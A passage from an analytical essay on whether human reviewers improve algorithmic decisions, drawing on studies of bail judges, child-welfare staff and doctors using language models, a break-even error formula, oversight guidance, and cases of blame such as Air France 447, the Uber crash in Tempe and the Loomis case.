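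Virginia introduced risk scores in the early 2000s for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with the aim of keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for a recommendation of leniency. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, so the scores did influence judges. But fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to prison got one. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time.

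Not all of these overrides should count as mistakes. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The judges were protecting young defendants from a rule that many people would consider unjust, but this counts as poor performance if they are assessed on predictive accuracy. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall, so the judges' discretion led to more incarceration among other defendants.

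But racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because judges used their discretion to treat high-scoring white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same score.

Kentucky tried to keep more people out of jail before trial by giving judges recommendations. The state already rated each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In the spring of 2011, about 90 percent of cases were rated low or moderate, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). That June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. Full compliance would have raised the share of defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points, but the share rose by 4, as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report.

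The law still changed many bail decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation by itself increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The scoring method had not changed, so judges had no better prediction than before. Albright argues that they became more lenient because they could now share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. An earlier version of the study (Albright, 2023) also found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants.

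Neither study shows how good the judges' overrides were as predictions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) measured this in a large city on the American east coast, using data from October 2016 to March 2020 (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 2024). Judges overrode the algorithm for 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

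A judge may override an algorithm because she wants to release more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 80 to release. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases reach judges more or less at random, so the researchers used the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

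Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For nearly 70 percent of them, the overrides were no better than random. On average, judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The judges erred by wrongly overriding the algorithm, not by deferring to it too much, so a rule that encouraged them to disagree more often would probably have made things worse.

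The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for apparently similar defendants, but made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges also became much more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants.

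Public scrutiny did not help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' rate of misconduct hardly changed.

### Agencies whose staff almost never disagree

Unlike these judges, officials in some public agencies rarely change the program's result. Spain's police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again, and her level of protection depends on the score. According to a 2022 audit by Eticas, a Spanish foundation that examines algorithms, officers kept the program's score in about 95 percent of cases, though they could raise it. In Poland, advisers who could change a job seeker's category did so in fewer than one case in a hundred,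 according to Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group.

The Polish rate is stronger evidence than the VioGén figure that reviewers miss mistakes. Careful officers might also keep 95 percent of VioGén's scores, so one would need to know whether the scores they changed were the wrong ones. But if the Polish advisers had corrected every mistake, the program would have been right more than 99 percent of the time, which is hard to believe of a program that sorted people so coarsely. The advisers almost certainly let many wrong categories stand.

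### Child-welfare workers who noticed

The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County's program for scoring reports of child neglect. For a time, a technical fault made the program display wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff decisions had changed when the county introduced the program, so staff were not simply ignoring it.

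The staff caught these mistakes in their everyday work, without knowing that anything was broken. But the mistakes were scores that the program had miscalculated. The study cannot show whether staff would notice a score that was calculated correctly from a biased model, and a family treated unfairly by such a model would need them to notice.

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a trial with child-protection teams in a Colorado county, described in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*. The teams saw an algorithm's risk score for some reports, chosen at random, and not for others. Where they had the score, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries, and racial disparities narrowed. The teams' notes suggest that the score freed them to concentrate on other details of the allegation; the improvement did not come from obeying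 it. The trial is strong evidence that staff can protect children better with a score than without one, but weaker evidence about how well reviewers act as a check on a machine, since the staff still made the decisions.

These workers had several advantages over the Polish advisers and most of the judges. Staff in Allegheny County could compare the score with the caller's account of what was happening to the child, which the score did not include. Some of the wrong scores must have looked odd next to a family's history. In Colorado, a team discussed each case before deciding. The 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm also used relevant facts that it lacked. But extra information is not enough, since the other judges had it too and used it badly.

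### Doctors who take advice from language models

All these studies are about older systems, most of which produced a score or a grade. A language model can also produce a fluent written argument for its answer, and most trials of how language models affect professionals have been in medicine.

*AI Consilium* summarises several trials of doctors working with AI. In a randomised trial (Goh and colleagues, 2024), doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did very well. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested having the AI give either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements improved the doctors' diagnoses, but neither was clearly better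 than the AI alone. The three trials give little evidence that adding a doctor makes the model's answers more accurate.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at what happens when the model is wrong. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI system called CORA, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA. Physicians corrected a wrong answer in 110 cases and gave up a right one in 23.

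CORA alone would probably have done better still. Going by figures from Chanda and colleagues, it was right on about 87 percent of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated its sources. The comparison is rough because those were only some of the questions, but it fits the pattern in the older experiments.

When the physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own answer in 64.6 percent of cases, so they were far from deferring blindly. But this figure overstates how well they worked as reviewers, because it leaves out the questions they had got wrong themselves, where they had no correct answer to compare with CORA's mistake.

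Physicians resisted CORA's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. But the physicians had read and judged the sources, as a conscientious reviewer should, and they still gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA.

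## Under what conditions does human review help?

Whether review reduces the number of wrong decisions depends on three rates: the system's error rate, e, the reviewers' catch rate, c, and their false-override rate, f. The wrong outputs that reviewers miss make up a share e(1 − c) of all decisions, and the correct outputs that they spoil make up (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore

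e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if ec > (1 − e)f.

The invented benefits agency gets 5 percent of its decisions wrong. Suppose its reviewers check all 100,000 claims, correct 30 percent of the wrong decisions and wrongly change 2 percent of the correct ones. They correct 1,500 errors and create 1,900, so the total rises from 5,000 to 5,400. The number of people wrongly refused also rises, from 4,000 to 4,380, because the reviewers reverse 1,200 wrong refusals but turn 1,580 of the 79,000 correct approvals into refusals.

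These reviewers catch 30 percent of wrong decisions, so they break even if they override about 1.6 percent of correct ones. This limit is low because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, and it falls further as systems improve. If the system were wrong in only 1 percent of claims, the same reviewers would add more errors than they fixed once they overrode more than 0.3 percent of correct decisions.

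The agency would do much better if reviewers checked only the 20,000 refusals, one in five of which is wrong. At the same two rates, they would correct 1,200 wrong refusals and wrongly approve 320 claims, reducing total errors to 4,120. The break-even false-override rate would rise to 7.5 percent, and nobody could lose an approved claim in review.

### When some mistakes are worse than others

The formula counts every mistake equally, but a family may lose its home after a wrong refusal, while a wrong approval mostly costs the agency money. Suppose the agency decides that one wrong refusal is as bad as three wrong approvals. A reviewer who thinks a refusal has a 30 percent chance of being wrong should then reverse it, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the reviewer should let the refusal stand.

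If a wrong refusal were more than four times as bad as a wrong approval, the agency would do better to pay all 20,000 refused claimants than to let the refusals stand. Few agencies would accept that, and the law would normally forbid it. Reviewers who check all 100,000 claims make the results worse however the two kinds of error are weighted, because they add 380 wrong refusals and 20 wrong approvals.

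### Skill and readiness to intervene

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to reviewers, whose catch rate depends on both their sensitivity and their threshold. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and the threshold is the amount of evidence a reviewer wants before intervening. Lowering the threshold raises the catch rate, but it also raises the false-override rate. Only better sensitivity can raise the catch rate without raising the false-override rate.

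The table shows three groups of reviewers with the same sensitivity but different thresholds. It uses the theory's standard simplifying assumption that the evidence about correct and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width.

| Reviewers intervene | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 60% | 10% | 3,000 | 9,600 | 11,600 |
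| As in the example | 30% | 2% | 1,500 | 1,900 | 5,400 |
| Only when nearly sure | 12% | 0.4% | 610 | 340 | 4,730 |

In the table, human review helps only in the group that changes the fewest decisions. Its reviewers change fewer than one in a hundred and still miss 88 percent of the mistakes. Green notes that several official guidance documents treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that decisions are really automated. Under such guidance, the only group that helps would also be the one most suspected of leaving decisions to the algorithm.

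No threshold for intervening is right for every task. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* bases the best threshold on the costs and benefits of each outcome, so a reviewer who protects people from losing their homes should intervene on weaker evidence than one who checks parking fines. The design of the software can also shift the threshold, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal such a shift.

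### What changes the two rates

Reviewers need enough time to find evidence of a mistake. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The time needed depends on the question. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

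Extra time does little to help a reviewer who has only the data the system used. Green quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called monitoring a machine that does the job better than its overseer "an impossible task". The task is easier when the reviewer has information the system didn't, such as a payslip or a phone call with the claimant. The caller's account helped child-welfare workers in Allegheny County in a similar way.

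Expertise helps too. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people who judged well alone also judged well with an AI adviser. But the EDPS cites a study of 27 radiologists in which wrong AI suggestions made even the experienced ones much less accurate at reading mammograms. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. If so, an agency whose staff have spent ten years only checking decisions may have nobody left who can make them.

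A reviewer who knows that an output is wrong may still leave it unchanged. One reason the Polish advisers almost never changed a job seeker's category, according to the EDPS, was that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Targets can have the same effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayments from welfare recipients, staff had targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many sent notices without proper review.

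If officials must justify overriding a system's decision but not agreeing with it, they will probably override less readily. Having to type in the right value seems to have had the same effect in the data-labelling experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*. Such a rule would protect claimants from officials who override too readily, as most of the bail judges did, but would hurt claimants where officials already override too little.

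Motivation can also fade over months of routine work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. A better interface made the work more interesting, but the tutors still doubted that their corrections had any effect. The study was small, but a benefits clerk who never learns what happened to a corrected claim is in much the same position.

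### Judging before seeing the output

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's output, so that the output cannot influence them. Berger and colleagues examined a strict version in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers used ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest, to reconstruct how this would have worked.

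The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it did almost 12 points worse in cases where the AI was wrong. When people with a correct first answer saw wrong AI advice, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. Under the procedure, when the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the tiebreaker rejected that answer only 47 percent of the time, because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, and tiebreakers confirmed its correct answers far more often than people with AI advice accepted them.

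A benefits agency that worked this way would also need more staff time than one with no system. Someone has to decide every case from scratch, and between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person.

The EDPS also suggests the "four-eyes principle", under which a second reviewer checks the first. Its effect depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose two of the agency's reviewers check every claim separately and make unrelated mistakes. If they change a decision only when both want to, they catch 9 percent of the errors and wrongly change 0.04 percent of the correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 5,000 to about 4,590. If either can change a decision alone, the number rises to about 6,200. Real colleagues share training, files and habits, so requiring both to agree would probably help less than this.

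### Prompts and explanations

Software can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make reviewers think before they accept an output, for example by requiring them to say why it might be wrong. In an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. They worked best for people who enjoy demanding thought, and there was a trade-off between people's performance and how much they liked the system. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much interruption can also lower performance. An agency that used such prompts would have to stop annoyed staff from clicking through them.

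The prompts do not work in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of prompt failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Reducing wrong acceptances is also not enough, because the formula includes the false-override rate, which rises if a prompt makes people more suspicious of every output.

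Giving reviewers explanations has worked less well. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when they were shown wrong recommendations with short, simple explanations. Green cites research in which people trusted an algorithm more after reading explanations that had nothing to do with how it worked.

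*AI Watchdog* also summarises five studies, with a total of 731 participants, which suggest that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking the AI's answer takes less effort than solving the task without it. A benefits clerk can quickly check the explanation "refused because the employer reported an income of 3,100 euros" against a payslip, but a list of the weights of forty factors in a credit score gives a bank clerk nothing to check. Clearer presentation may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out an AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

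### Planted test cases

Airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff watch, and tell the staff at once whether they spotted the threat. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, because attention tends to lapse when real failures are rare. An agency could mix decisions on claims that it knows are wrong into the ones reviewers check, provided it removes them before they affect anyone.

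Planted cases would also let the agency measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes, and known correct decisions would show how often they wrongly override the system. But such tests can include only mistakes that somebody has thought of. Evidence from airports is also a weak guide to how well the method would work in a benefits office, where mistakes seldom have a pattern that reviewers can learn to recognise.

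The EDPS also wants reviewers to see examples of the system's failures during training, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. Green agrees that training helps somewhat, but finds from older studies that it does not remove the bias.

### Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested in 2000 whether people rely less on automation when they must answer for their accuracy or overall performance. A thesis by Wilkins cites the study as evidence that accountability improves performance. A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students use an automated aid to identify friends and enemies in a simulated military task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but the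 difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

Accountability has had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable in a simulated flight and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but that may be only because careful pilots also feel responsible. In a hiring study described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding people that the final decision was theirs also did not help, but giving them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did.

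Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy also requires someone to find out which decisions were right. If a benefits agency investigates overpayments but never wrong refusals, its reviewers will learn to refuse claims.

### Volume and cost

Careful review of every decision takes a lot of staff time. At 15 minutes per claim, the benefits agency would need 25,000 hours a year to review all 100,000 claims, or about fifteen full-time employees. If the reviewers caught 30 percent of the errors, each correction would take about 17 hours of work, before counting the new mistakes they introduced. Checking only the refusals would take 5,000 hours, or about four hours per correction.

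Agencies can narrow the work further by sending people only the doubtful cases. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a way to do this while keeping the error rate among answers released without expert review within a set limit. Experts first judge some of the AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation then uses those judgments to choose a rule for which answers to release and which to send to an expert.

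When a system sends only its doubtful cases to people, the amount of review this saves depends on how well it identifies those cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. Presumably the second system's confidence predicted its mistakes better. The EDPS warns that a system may fail to hand over cases it cannot handle. For instance, a mistyped income can still lead to a refusal with high confidence.

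Where even this is too much work, an agency can test the system by reviewing a sample. If it examined 1,000 random claims, about 50 would contain an error, and a pattern among those could reveal a fault that affects thousands. But the EDPS points out that reviewers usually see sampled decisions after they have taken effect, and that the review doesn't protect people outside the sample. It therefore wants samples to cover different groups of people and to be larger where the risk is higher.

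### What the EDPS and researchers require

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions on which the EDPS bases its guidance. Reviewers must be able to intervene, have the information to judge the output, be free to act on their judgment, and intend to reduce the risks to the people concerned. The EDPS puts most of the burden on the organisation, which should provide time, training and decent working conditions and protect staff who overrule the system. It also wants regular outside audits of both the reviewers' behaviour and the software's performance. The guidance is not an interpretation of the law, and an agency can ignore it without breaking a rule.

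Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. In their framework, one group of people checks individual outputs, another looks for problems across many decisions and can have the system redesigned, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. This division makes sense for discrimination, because a reviewer who sees only one file cannot detect it. The framework also includes a template for recording who monitors which problems and who may take which actions in response. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might have left the work to the other.

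Neither document specifies how many mistakes reviewers must catch. The EDPS calls for standard measures of oversight, and Gaube and colleagues list evaluation among the unsolved problems. Part of the difficulty is the resources required. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists, which are simple but may not work, with experiments, which take far more resources. An agency could meet every checklist requirement for training, time and authority and still have reviewers who raise its errors from 5,000 to 5,400.

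### Green's alternative: proof and public approval

Green's proposal for institutional oversight would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions, and to run the experiments as part of that justification. Some uses would be forbidden no matter how accurate the algorithm was, and Green cites scholars and communities who think police facial recognition is one of them. For other uses, an agency would have to consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

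If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, Green would rely mostly on the algorithm, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. Checking whether someone meets the income limit for a benefit could be one such case. If a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

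Green suggests that an agency planning to combine people and an algorithm test the combination first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use it. The agency should adopt the system only if the tests suggest that decisions improve and that staff can do the checking expected of them. It should then keep monitoring the system, for instance by comparing overrides across racial groups. None of the oversight policies Green surveyed in 2022 required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

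The tests would have to be large. Suppose the benefits agency gave its reviewers 1,000 decisions known to be correct, and they wrongly changed 20. The measured false-override rate would be 2 percent, plus or minus about 0.9 points, so the agency could not tell whether the true rate was above or below the break-even rate of 1.6 percent. It would need more than 4,000 such decisions to be reasonably sure, and somebody would have to establish the right answer to each. A national agency can afford that, but a small town probably can't unless it shares a system and its test results with other towns.

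Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of the approval that the public or an elected body must then give. City departments there have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its plan, takes comments and explains how it has responded. The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before use.

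Public approval has a weakness, since most voters will never claim the benefit in question and may welcome a system that refuses too many people. Green regards public participation in such decisions as an unsolved problem. His proposal also covers only government, so banks and employers would not have to prove anything. But it would let the public see the evidence about reviewers while the agency could still reject the system. It would also hold the agency's leaders responsible for that choice, whereas current oversight rules tend to leave the blame with the clerk who approved the output.

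## Who is blamed when a reviewer approves a wrong decision?

When a clerk approves a refusal, the clerk's name is attached to it. This can help the claimant, who then knows whom to ask, but it can also draw attention away from the people who chose the system and set the clerk's workload. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) named this second effect after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology.

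One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for France in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and left two fairly young pilots in control. They had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. One wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The other tried to take over, but neither could feel through the controls what his colleague was doing. When the plane tilted very steeply, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

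French investigators listed several causes for the crash of Flight 447, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the sensors' icing problem and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish traces part of the imbalance to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed on Flight 447. The developer of benefits software sold with the instruction "staff must check every refusal" has a similar defence.

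Elish studied a handful of accidents and how people perceived them, but not legal liability. In her counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the manufacturer took the blame, not the technicians. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when a failure is sudden and public, and when they could have seen that something was wrong. A clerk whose file contained a payslip contradicting the refusal is easier to blame than one who saw only a score.

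### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was or that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had deactivated automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver instead. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each test car to one, while some competitors used two (Fortune, 2019). The unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

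Vasquez was looking down. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said that she was reading a work messaging program, and that the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat.

Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms before the end of the month (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She sent the question of the driver's criminal liability back to the first office and recommended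 that an expert analyse what a person in that seat would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board had found that her failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash. The other causes it listed were Uber's inadequate safety procedures, its ineffective oversight of its drivers, Arizona's weak supervision of the tests, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

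Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. She could have watched the road, which might have prevented the crash. But Uber had asked her to stay alert for hours while a machine did the work, which people do badly. Research cited in Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019) found that drivers who have handed control to a car need around 10 seconds to take it back and 30 to 40 to drive adequately again. Even if the car had sounded an alarm as soon as it detected Herzberg, an inattentive driver would probably have reacted too late. A second employee or working emergency brakes would have made her lapse less dangerous, and only Uber could provide those.

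### From the manager's choices to the clerk's signature

The same thing can happen in an office. In the invented benefits agency, a developer designs the screen, and managers set the cut-off and allow the clerk two minutes per refusal. If the clerk catches 30 percent of the 4,000 wrong refusals, the clerk approves and signs the other 2,800. Anyone who later opens one of those files will find a payslip, a signature and what looks like a careless mistake, but not the staffing plan that made thousands of such mistakes predictable.

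One argument is that whoever approves a wrong decision is blamed for it, so the people with the most control over the error rate get the least blame. Austin Clyde (2021) makes this argument about social media in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. Software selects the posts that moderators see, and the company tells them how to label each one, so they are held responsible for decisions without having any power over the system.

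The argument is weakest on compensation. In civil law, an employer normally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong. Proving that the clerk was careless therefore strengthens a claimant's case against the agency. In Tempe, too, the company settled with the family.

However, this rule usually applies only if the employee was negligent, and a clerk who did as well as anyone could in two minutes may not have been. The claimant would then have to prove that the managers were at fault. The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors. It also doesn't make a separate company that developed the software pay, which depends on how the law divides liability between companies. Reviewers still face any criminal sentence or loss of a professional licence themselves. The term "moral crumple zone" therefore describes criminal charges,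 professional discipline and public reputation better than it describes compensation.

### How people divide the blame

Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about invented crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, as in Tempe, they blamed the machine less. A human mistake seems to distract people from the machine's.

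Professionals must also consider whether it is safer to follow a machine or to overrule it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, others that an AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

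| Share of mock jurors who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The first two rows differ too little to show that an AI making the same mistake protects the radiologist. But jurors clearly blamed the radiologist more for overruling a correct AI. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms reduced this effect, especially in the brain bleed case.

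Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) found something similar in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults. When an AI recommended standard treatment and the patient was harmed, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more leniently than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, participants did not judge doctors more leniently for rejecting it.

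The participants read short written cases and did not deliberate as a jury or hear lengthy expert testimony. But if real juries react the same way, reviewers who worry about being sued have a reason to agree with the machine. Exposing reviewers to blame to make them more careful could then increase automation bias instead. The effect would be strongest where the machine's warnings stay on file and nobody records how many were false.

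### A score the judge was free to ignore

A reviewer can also make it harder to challenge the system itself. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors had accused Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk program COMPAS rated him high on all three of its scales. The trial judge told him that the assessment identified him as a high risk to the community, and cited the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and his record as reasons for refusing probation. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

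Loomis objected that the developer kept the program's method secret, so he could not check whether his score was accurate. He also argued that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The court noted that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it overestimated the risk posed by minority offenders. It ordered that judges receive written warnings about these points, and ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison, or for how long.

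The court still upheld the sentence, because the score had not been decisive. It reasoned that judges would exercise discretion and would have to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. It concluded that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight". The judge had later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

The court may well have been right about Loomis, whose own lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Loomis could also check the 21 answers about his criminal history that were attached to the report. But the ruling relies on judges to make up for faults in a program that they, like defendants, cannot inspect. A judge who is warned that scores may be too high for some groups still can't tell whether a particular defendant's eight should have been a five. Most of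 the bail judges studied made worse predictions when they overrode an algorithm, which gives little reason to think discretion will correct the score. Under Wisconsin law a defendant must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, which is very hard once the judge has listed several proper ones.

### Why organisations want a human in the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, show that American law often gives organisations reasons to add a person that are unrelated to catching mistakes. Some laws explicitly require a human, like Colorado's rule on government use of facial recognition. Others do so unintentionally, because lawmakers wrote them before anyone imagined automating the task. For example, only certain professionals may prescribe medicines, so a program that recommends drugs needs one of them to sign.

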